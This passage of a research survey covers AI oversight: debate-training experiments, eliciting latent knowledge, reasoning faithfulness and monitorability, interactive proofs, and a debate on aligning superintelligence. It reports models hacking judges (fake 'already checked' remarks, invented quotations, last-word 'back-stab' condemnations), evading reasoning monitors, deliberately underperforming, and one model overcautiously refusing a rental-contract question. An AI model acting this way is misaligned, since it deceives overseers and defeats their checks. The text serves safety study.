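In the baseline the coefficient fell steadily, but with a critic it stayed level for much longer. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this also explains the higher peak, because the generator could keep learning mathematics longer before persuasion became the easier way to earn reward, though they don't claim to know the mechanism. Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable, and they used half of each batch to train the critic.

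### What the models learned

The baseline generator learned to impersonate its judge by adding comments to its solutions as if the judge or a critic had already checked them. Around 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. During this training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

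In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile during the day, in numbered order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the problem asks how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. The generator wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it counted only which of the first seven letters were still on the pile and got 2⁷ = 128 orders. In fact, the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over every possible pile gives 704. The generator's solution included the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win". Bob was the critic's name, but no critic took part in the baseline. The judge repeated the generator's argument and approved it.

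Tricks like this work on almost any problem, while a method for solving one problem may be useless for the next. That could explain why the baseline hacked its judge faster when the researchers trained it on only a fifth of the problems. They worry that a model could learn a trick on a few problems and then use it everywhere.

When trained with a critic, the generator didn't develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

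The researchers instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and raised only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. When the researchers told it instead to give the strongest evidence against every solution, it ended up behaving the same way. This is unsurprising given the reward, because a critic that confirms a correct solution will probably lose all eight votes and get nothing, while one that wins a single vote with a quibble gets 0.125.

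In another experiment, training overrode a bad instruction. The researchers told the generator to hide a mistake in its solution and give a wrong answer. At first it complied, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Later in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, presumably because that was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired a dishonest goal during earlier training might not drop it so easily.

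### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely on what the players told it. The baseline generator hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the generator rebut the critique slowed it more. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to the stronger judge's with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, rebuttals had not helped the stronger judge, apparently because its verdicts were already reliable without them.

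The debates were much worse than these figures suggest. When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the generator's solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capital letters. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. In its rebuttals, the generator also used capitals and made accusations. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read a rebuttal, and the first solutions improved, so the extra round seems to have helped despite what the players wrote in it. Developers could at least stop the invented quotations by using software to check whether each quoted passage appears in the solution, as was done for GopherCite.

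The model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the critic had an alternative to bluffing. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train the model as a critic. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for giving the correct verdict itself, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap on summaries, where models recognised bad answers without stating a flaw that a person could confirm. The judge here may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict. In either case, the critic could reach correct verdicts that it couldn't get the judge to accept, and this limits how much debate can improve the reward.

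### The limit on the critic's words

All of these results depended on keeping the critiques short. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding them. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way.

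A critic can often explain a mathematical error briefly. In one debate, the generator calculated a minimum from a value that no real numbers could produce under the problem's conditions. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. But 100 words would hardly be enough to show that a summary plays down a lawsuit, or that an experiment has a subtle flaw. On such tasks, the word limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge might also stop it from explaining what is wrong.

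Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the generator hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. When the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

It is unclear how far the success carries over to other work. A judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one where correctness is a matter of interpretation. The judge and the players also came from the same family of models and had similar training, so the judge is a doubtful substitute for a human judge.

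### An experiment in which judge hacking got worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a smaller experiment, described in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The generator's accuracy rose to a level between that of a consultant without a critic and that of a model with verified rewards. But in debates where the critic spoke twice, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

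The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, which persuaded the judge. It also learned what the researchers call a back-stab strategy. It agreed in its first statement that the solution appeared correct, then declared it "INCORRECT" in its last, when the generator could no longer reply. The same thing happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

The generator kept improving while the judge got worse because this training method compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that earn more reward than the average. Suppose the judge once approved 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and now approves 30% and 5%. It rejects more right answers, but they still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training still favours them. By contrast, the generator that impersonated its judge raised the approval rate of wrong answers.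 A critic that hacks the judge may therefore do less damage to the generator's answers than a generator that does, at least until the judge rejects nearly everything and right answers lose their advantage.

The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
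| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Nearly solved at the start |
| Critic's statements | One | One or two |
| Length limit | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Judge during training | Verdicts held up | Rejected more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They think Wells and colleagues had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave it any room to improve, whereas the Gemini model still had a lot to learn in both roles. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, because the critic has no incentive to be honest and always speaks last. But both were also true of the critic in the main Gemini debates. The length limit seems a likelier explanation, since the Gemini critic also overwhelmed its judge until the researchers imposed one. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so this is a guess.

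The Qwen results are also preliminary. They come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. The researchers suggest penalising the critic when the generator can show that a critique is spurious, or having both players make their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether these changes would make the method reliable or whether the critic would keep finding new ways to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues likewise describe exploitation of judges as an open challenge for debate training.

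### Whether the critic has to learn

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so another group looked for a substitute. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 statements per problem, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model scored the debates. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring solutions, which pushes answers towards whatever the judge rewards, as training would.

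Suppose the judge gives solution A 0.9 on its own but 0.3 after reading its strongest critique, and gives solution B 0.8 on its own and 0.7 after its strongest critique. Selection would then favor A without a critic but B with one. This method also let the researchers make selection stricter for the generator and the critic separately, to see which mattered.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. If this holds in training, developers could skip training a critic. That would also fit the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a single critique from an untrained critic gave most of the benefit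 of a debate.

Google DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest the opposite. When the critic was a frozen model that didn't train with the generator, the results were no better than the baseline. This may be because a generator in training can learn a trick that works against a fixed critic on every problem. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't reveal this, because it selected among solutions to one problem at a time and nothing carried over to the next. Their main analysis also used only 28 problems, and they gave the critic no private reasoning and couldn't rule out a small benefit from better critiques. Google DeepMind's result is more relevant to long training runs, though its researchers describe it only briefly.

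### What a claim of honesty would need

Even if debate training always worked, a developer would need more to claim that an agent is honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking data. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, then sends out something like a research paper, and the operators reset the data centre. The agent trains on debate beforehand and keeps training while in use.

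The argument needs all of the following, and the experiments bear on only some of them:

| What must hold | Evidence from the training experiments |
|---|---|
| Training finds nearly the best way to play, and doesn't just stop improving | Some: both players stopped improving, but accuracy stayed below the level with verified rewards |
| The models don't avoid winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | Very little: a generator stopped obeying an instruction to answer wrongly |
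| False arguments that neither player can refute don't win | Very little: the problems were short and had clear answers |
| Small errors in the parts of an argument don't change its conclusion | None |
| Human verdicts, and the model that imitates them, have no large systematic errors | None on people: the experiments used model judges, and the players exploited their errors |
| The agent stays about as accurate in use, because training continues | Some: the judge's verdicts held up over a long run, but on one kind of problem |
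| The few errors that remain can't add up to a disaster | None |

The first requirement is hard to check. Kenton and colleagues paired generators and critics from different stages of training and found that the critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and the generator at about 40%. Yet the separate test with the answer key showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones much better than its critiques suggested. Models can apparently stop improving well short of the best play, even if none is holding back on purpose. Deliberate holding back, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking, would be harder to detect, and they say nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

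Whether the judge's verdicts stay good matters more here than in ordinary training, because the agent never stops training. A method that peaks and then declines would make the agent less accurate the longer it was in use. The Gemini result is encouraging on this point, but the experiment used the same kind of problem throughout, while the agent's research questions would change over time.

Whether the last requirement is met depends on the setting. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% of them are bad, it takes at most about ten bad actions on average. Buhl and colleagues assume that each of these does as much harm as possible. The work is safe only if successful sabotage would take many more than ten bad actions and the agent can't spread its sabotage over several runs. The argument fails where a single action could be disastrous.

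Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* objects to the wider approach. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases have mostly been written to justify a system after its development. On that view, filling in the missing evidence would not be enough, because developers should have used the argument to shape the system from the start.

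The sketch also calls an agent "honest" if it gives correct answers. This narrow definition leaves room for the hidden slants that Holland and colleagues describe. The Gemini experiment used a similarly narrow standard, since the judge ruled only on the final answer. If the critic found a faulty step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was wrong, and a generator that reached the right number by bad reasoning could earn full reward.

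## Whether a model's explanation shows what it knows

Even sound reasoning can mislead a judge if it isn't the reasoning that produced the answer. In 2022 Shah and Irving called such an after-the-fact explanation a rationalisation. Suppose an agent recommends the operation to the cellist because training taught it that users accept whichever treatment starts sooner. It then cites the two death rates, which are accurate and favour the operation, so a judge finds nothing wrong. But the rates don't help the judge predict what the agent will recommend when the treatment that starts sooner is the worse one.

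A full record of the agent's reasoning would include the real cause but could be far too long to read, so the judge has to rely on a short account. She needs some reason to think the account matches what the model has represented.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The building protects a diamond, and an AI system operates its machinery, which is too complicated for the owner to operate. One model in the system, the predictor, takes a camera's recording so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for a plan whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

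Some plans keep thieves out, while others let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Suppose that, out of a million plans, 50 protect the diamond and 200 only make the camera show one. All 250 videos look the same, so a search that picks one of these plans at random will pick a bad one 80% of the time, even if no part of the system aims to deceive anyone.

The owner could install more cameras, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool those too. Christiano and colleagues argued that the predictor already has the missing information, because it must somehow represent the tampering to predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft. They call this latent knowledge because it affects the predictions without appearing in the video.

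To get at this knowledge, developers could add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on simple cases where people can be sure what happened. This could produce a direct translator, which answers from the predictor's representation of the diamond, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

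| What happens | Person watching believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | The diamond is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | The diamond is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Training can use only cases like the first two, because people would label the third one wrongly. Both reporters do equally well on these cases, so training on them does not favour the honest one. If people mislabel some of them, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if 990 of 1,000 labels are right, a direct translator that is always right matches 990 of them, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

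### When the person who tampered supplies the label

One proposed fix is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. An observer who checks three at random will miss the tampering 97% of the time and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observers will make the same mistakes, so training on the operator's labels will favour the direct translator. OpenAI used a similar idea for CriticGPT, having contractors insert bugs into code and then rank critiques of that code.

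Training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more careful person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would also match the operator's labels. Later, the vault's AI system might exploit a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulated person would find nothing wrong, so the reporter's answer would be that the diamond was safe.

Christiano and colleagues then considered giving the operator AI assistants trained by debate or a similar method. They assumed that the assistants worked as well as anyone could hope, explaining new science honestly and helping her devise tampering that no unaided person would understand. But a reporter could still learn to simulate a person with the same assistants. That reporter would fail on anything the predictor had learned that the assistants could not explain to her with a reasonable amount of resources. For example, training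 a model to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why.

Quoted evidence, critiques and debate all have this limit because they reward what convinces a judge. Good help lets the judge confirm more truths. But if a debater correctly says that the camera is showing a fake and the judge has no way to check, the debater has no advantage over an opponent who denies it. Models have recognised flaws in summaries but not stated them in a way that people could confirm, which may be an early, mild case of this problem.

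Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case, rejecting a method as soon as they could describe a plausible situation in which it failed. So their counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

### How much a theorem adds

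Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated the argument mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* but offered no solution. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives what the agent considers most probable. Suppose an engineer correctly labels 10,000 short programs as working or broken, and an agent learns to predict her labels. The agent may have learned which programs are broken or what she would say. These lead to different answers only when a program has a flaw too subtle for her to notice.

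They proved that if the judge's mistakes in training follow a pattern an agent can learn, any agent that earns the highest possible reward in every situation is imitating her. They also proved that if she makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator, provided the training process does not favor some agents over others that perform equally well.

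The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It means that developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent by judging behaviour alone, but it doesn't establish how likely they are to get one. Real training favours some rules over others. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's errors. A direct translator might be the simpler rule, since a human simulator needs a model of everything a person believes. But Christiano and colleagues pointed out that translation becomes more complicated as the predictor's model of the world grows, while simulating a person does not.

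Harris and colleagues tried to make honesty easier to learn by telling a model how flawed its feedback was. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, but it also earned some reward for agreeing with wrong answers. A label in each prompt gave the size of that reward. After training, the researchers used a label the model had never seen, describing a judge who gives no credit for agreeing with mistakes. Accuracy averaged 74%, compared with about 52% after training without labels, although three of the nine runs failed.

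Part of this training still rewarded the truth. Agreeing with a wrong answer scored between 0.5 and 1.5 points and rejecting it scored 1, so the right verdict scored higher whenever the label was below 1. Developers supervising a very capable agent would also need to know how their judgement fails before they could describe those failures in a label.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning is faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

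Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, including a suggested answer, a visual pattern and unethically obtained information. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is a poor sign that an explanation is complete. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

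Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions. Hints influenced 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its influenced answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's type and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

These figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The higher figures are therefore not enough to conclude that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

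A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hints' influence but hide it from users. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a judge who reads only the answer, like the one in Google DeepMind's debate experiment, will miss most acknowledgements.

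A model that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily concealing it. Young describes another experiment, on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern held for other models, written reasoning would be more useful for finding misconduct than the average rates suggest. But it would still be a poor guide to why a model gave an ordinary answer, such as the advice to the cellist.

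OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model is monitorable if someone who reads its reasoning can detect the behaviour that matters, even if the reasoning omits other causes. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and had more control over what it wrote there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The model's system card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

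OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, and thought evasion might mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considered Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags for the same conduct.

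Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard.

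### Checking a claim without seeing the reasoning

The judge may not need to know how a model reached its answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that she can accept a claim because it has passed enough checks, even if the model's explanation is a rationalisation.

Suppose a model claims that multiplying one 100 × 100 matrix (a table of numbers) by another gives a certain third matrix. Checking this directly takes a million multiplications. The judge can instead pick a random list of 100 zeros and ones, multiply it by the second matrix, and multiply the result by the first. She then multiplies the same list by the claimed answer and compares the two results. This takes at most 30,000 multiplications, and a wrong answer fails at least half the time. The chance that a wrong answer passes five such checks, each with a new random list, is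 at most 1 in 32. This is true however the model found the answer, even if it was trying to deceive her.

For claims in ordinary language, Zhang and colleagues use the example of a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before interacting with the model, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. She then draws requirements at random and checks each against the original records. If at least one of the J requirements fails, a random check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a conflict.

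People make mistakes when they check things. If a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the organiser performs the check correctly with probability at least c, then the claim passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

With 100 requirements, q is 0.99. If c is 0.9, a false claim passes each check up to 99.1% of the time, and she needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a flawed schedule below 5%. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a given conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks save work only when each one has a good chance of exposing an error, as with the tables.

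The guarantee against false claims holds however cleverly the model answers, but only under demanding conditions: the claim must be definitely true or false, the checks must have a known chance of exposing an error, and the judge must perform them reliably even when the model's replies are confusing. The guarantee for true claims is weaker, because each extra check gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the organiser performs each of 332 checks correctly 90% of the time, the theorem's guaranteed minimum chance that she will accept a perfect schedule is practically zero.

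Zhang and colleagues assumed people's error rates and did not test the method on people. They did have a weaker model question a stronger one, but the weaker model did not follow the prescribed checks. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 6–9% of them. On a harder exam, where Sonnet answered normally, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones, so questioning Sonnet did not enable Haiku to tell right answers from wrong ones.

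### Deceptions that checks would miss

Whether a judge needs access to the model's knowledge depends on what she can check the claim against:

| What people fail to notice | Whether checking the claim would reveal it |
|---|---|
| An invented quotation, or last year's debt given as this year's | Yes, by comparison with the source |
| A false calculation or a hidden scheduling conflict | Yes, with enough suitable checks |
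| Unfavourable trials left out of a summary | Only with a complete list of trials from another source |
| A program that misbehaves on one rare input | Usually not, unless someone can prove how it behaves on every input |
| A theft that no camera or sensor records | No |
| An agent that deliberately performs below its ability | No, unless a test can establish what it is able to do |
| An accurate reason given in place of the real one | No |

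Random tests would almost certainly miss a flaw that affects one input in 10 billion. If a model put the flaw there, it may represent which input triggers it, and a judge could then find that input by asking one question, provided the model answered honestly. Deliberate underperformance is also hard to detect, because an agent that leaves a problem unsolved may have said nothing false. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in this way without being detected when told to.

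Researchers have tried to read knowledge directly from a model's internal activity. Harris and colleagues cite work in which such signals helped predict whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. If developers use human labels to find the signal, they face the same problem as with the reporter, because the signal may track what people believe instead of what is true. Some methods find a signal without labels, but someone still has to work out whether it tracks belief or truth, which would require testing it on cases where people don't know the answer.

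## The dispute over systems far more capable than people

Questions that nobody can answer are still a small part of what AI systems work on, but they could be most of the work of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything. At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving argued for 90 minutes about whether anyone can get such a system to do what people want. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. Irving helped propose debate and, with Shah, wrote the 2022 statement of DeepMind's goal. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence.

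*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns to state beliefs they suspected the other would reject. The listener raised a hand higher to show stronger disagreement. Yudkowsky first said that aligning a superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed what Resolution could achieve, followed by an in-depth discussion of scalable oversight.

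Irving and Yudkowsky both consider the situation dangerous, but they disagree about whether researchers could solve the problem in the time available. In an interview that Reed recorded in June 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, Irving said he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years. When asked about the right time to slow down, he answered "now". He thinks that AI companies' present plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

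### Why Yudkowsky thinks it is out of reach

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that engineers usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, but that once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, a failure leaves nobody to try again. Developers would have to rely on methods tested only on weaker systems, and those methods would have to work the first time on a system unlike any they had seen.

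He also argued that a system which learned perfectly from human raters would learn to exploit the raters' predictable errors. Reading the system's plans wouldn't help much, because people would want its help on exactly the problems where it knows things they don't.

Debate is supposed to help with both difficulties, but Yudkowsky doubted that people could keep very capable systems opposed to each other. He expected such systems to predict one another well enough to bargain and act together. Debate training doesn't reward bargaining, since one model loses whatever the other gains. The models would benefit from a bargain only if they had goals besides winning debates, and a judge couldn't tell from reading the debates whether they did.

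### Why Irving thinks it might not be

Irving puts more trust in opposition. He told 80,000 Hours about Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted state laws with hidden clauses that gave him power, which legislators noticed only after passing the bills. Irving thought a second Moses, working against the first, would have defeated the trick by pointing out the clauses. This is a good argument for debate when the deception is in one place and a judge can understand it once she sees it. Irving agrees that obfuscated arguments are different and that researchers have no good solution to them. He expects the problem to affect every form of scalable oversight, including those in which a model judges by written principles.

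Irving also hopes that developers don't need to get a model exactly right. A model that is nearly good enough might help choose training data that makes its successor slightly better. He describes this as a basin of attraction, where a ball rolls to the same place from any starting point inside the basin. If a model starts outside the basin, each generation might exploit its rewards a little more than the last.

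Suppose a model makes 5 bad decisions in 100, and each generation corrects 30% of its predecessor's bad decisions but adds one new one. The number falls and levels off near 3.3 (1 / 0.3). If each generation instead corrects 30% but adds new bad decisions equal to 40% of those it inherits, the number grows by 10% each time and doubles in about seven generations. The two cases would look almost the same for the first few generations.

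Irving doesn't claim to know whether the target has to be precise. If it does, he said, "we're not going to make it". Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky probably depends on this question.

### The shift past human level

Irving expects a change when systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. Developers can now mostly tell good work from bad, at least with effort. Everything they have learned about training comes from these conditions, and none of it was measured on systems more capable than their supervisors.

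In Irving's example, a Go program trained only against one fixed, weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving was once a fairly strong amateur, and he noticed that his own play got worse if he faced too many weak opponents. A judge who can't follow an agent's work is like the weak opponent, because the agent can win her approval without becoming good at the task.

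80,000 Hours objected that bad habits should make a system less capable as well as less trustworthy. Irving replied that developers can correct a loss of capability. The team behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once had a version that seemed superhuman when it played earlier versions of itself. A person then beat it easily, and the team changed the training. Developers notice a weak model because it's useless to them, but they may not notice a misaligned one until it has done something they can't undo.

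He asked his interviewer to imagine that each generation of models has a 20% chance of not working well and a 20% chance of being misaligned. Over five generations, developers should expect to waste about one on a model that doesn't work well. Their chance of avoiding a misaligned model in all five is 33% (0.8⁵).

### The bet that good behaviour carries over

Many people at AI companies expect a model that behaves well where people can judge it to keep behaving well where they can't. According to Irving, Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, already held this view when they both worked at OpenAI, and they sketched their disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought developers should train a model on good behaviour and then make it larger, and that the good behaviour would generalise.

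Irving distrusts this partly because of Sparrow, the DeepMind chatbot that cited evidence. After Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, the researchers also trained it on some poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems, because what it had learned about avoiding racism in answers did not carry over to poetry.

Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and a more capable one should be better at recognising what the two cases have in common. Irving accepts that generalisation may improve with capability, but thinks developers rely on this too much. He had recently asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, about his rental contract, and it refused because it misclassified the question as something like a cyberattack. The mistake was small and erred towards caution, but it shows that a capable model can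 still misjudge where a rule applies.

Research on personas, the clusters of traits that models pick up from human text, provides better evidence for both sides. Irving compares these clusters to political opinions, because if you know someone's view on one issue, you can often guess their views on logically unrelated ones. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without saying so, it also began to praise dictators. OpenAI later found that the effects of training on good behaviour spread in a similar way. If honesty on checkable questions belongs to the same cluster as honesty on uncheckable ones, training a model to be honest on checkable questions should make it somewhat more honest on the others.

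This is also one of Irving's main sources of hope, but he has two reservations. The first is that heavy training can damage the clusters. When researchers at UK AISI trained models to be consistent, the models' written reasoning could become harder to read, while a much lighter form of training avoided this. The second is that a cluster learned from people describes behaviour at a human level. A superintelligence would face choices that no person has faced, and something would have to determine what the traits mean for those choices.

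The companies also differ on which traits to train. Irving says Anthropic explains good conduct to its models and adds a few strict rules, whereas OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. He thinks both are combining this character training with scalable oversight and close monitoring. Developers have to use each model to help supervise the training of a more capable one, although in principle a perfectly good superintelligence could supervise the training of all its predecessors.

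### A bet with conditions

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about both AI risk and idealised values, breaks the bet into parts. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) outlined how developers could solve the highest-stakes version of the problem at a technical level. He had worked out this approach a month earlier in the essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

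In that essay, developers first make sure that a model follows instructions where it couldn't do serious damage, and that it isn't behaving well only because it expects them to check. They then study how models carry behaviour from one kind of situation to another, so that they can predict what this one will do when it could cause a disaster. Finally, they need instructions that rule out the disaster if the model follows them.

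This makes the bet more modest than the version Irving attributes to Amodei. Carlsmith doesn't need a model's values to be right in every respect, as long as it keeps following instructions. And a model that isn't trying to fool anyone is much easier to experiment on than one that is. If developers find that instruction-following carries over from short tasks to long ones and from English to code, each result gives them some reason to expect that it will carry over in the next case.

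The plan still needs judges to determine two things. The first is whether the model followed its instructions on tasks that people can't easily evaluate, which is the problem that critiques and debate address. The second is whether the model is faking, which a judge can't tell from its answers alone.

### Weak supervisors and stronger students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested the bet in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a weak model in place of the human judge. The weak model labelled examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much stronger model on those labels. They wanted to see whether the strong model would copy the mistakes or do better than its supervisor.

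They measured this as the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model gets 90% right when it learns from correct labels, the gap is 30 points. If the strong model gets 78% right when it learns from the weak model's labels, it has recovered 18 of those points, or 60% of the gap. A score of zero means the strong model does no better than the weak model that supervised it. Google DeepMind used the same kind of measure in its debate experiment.

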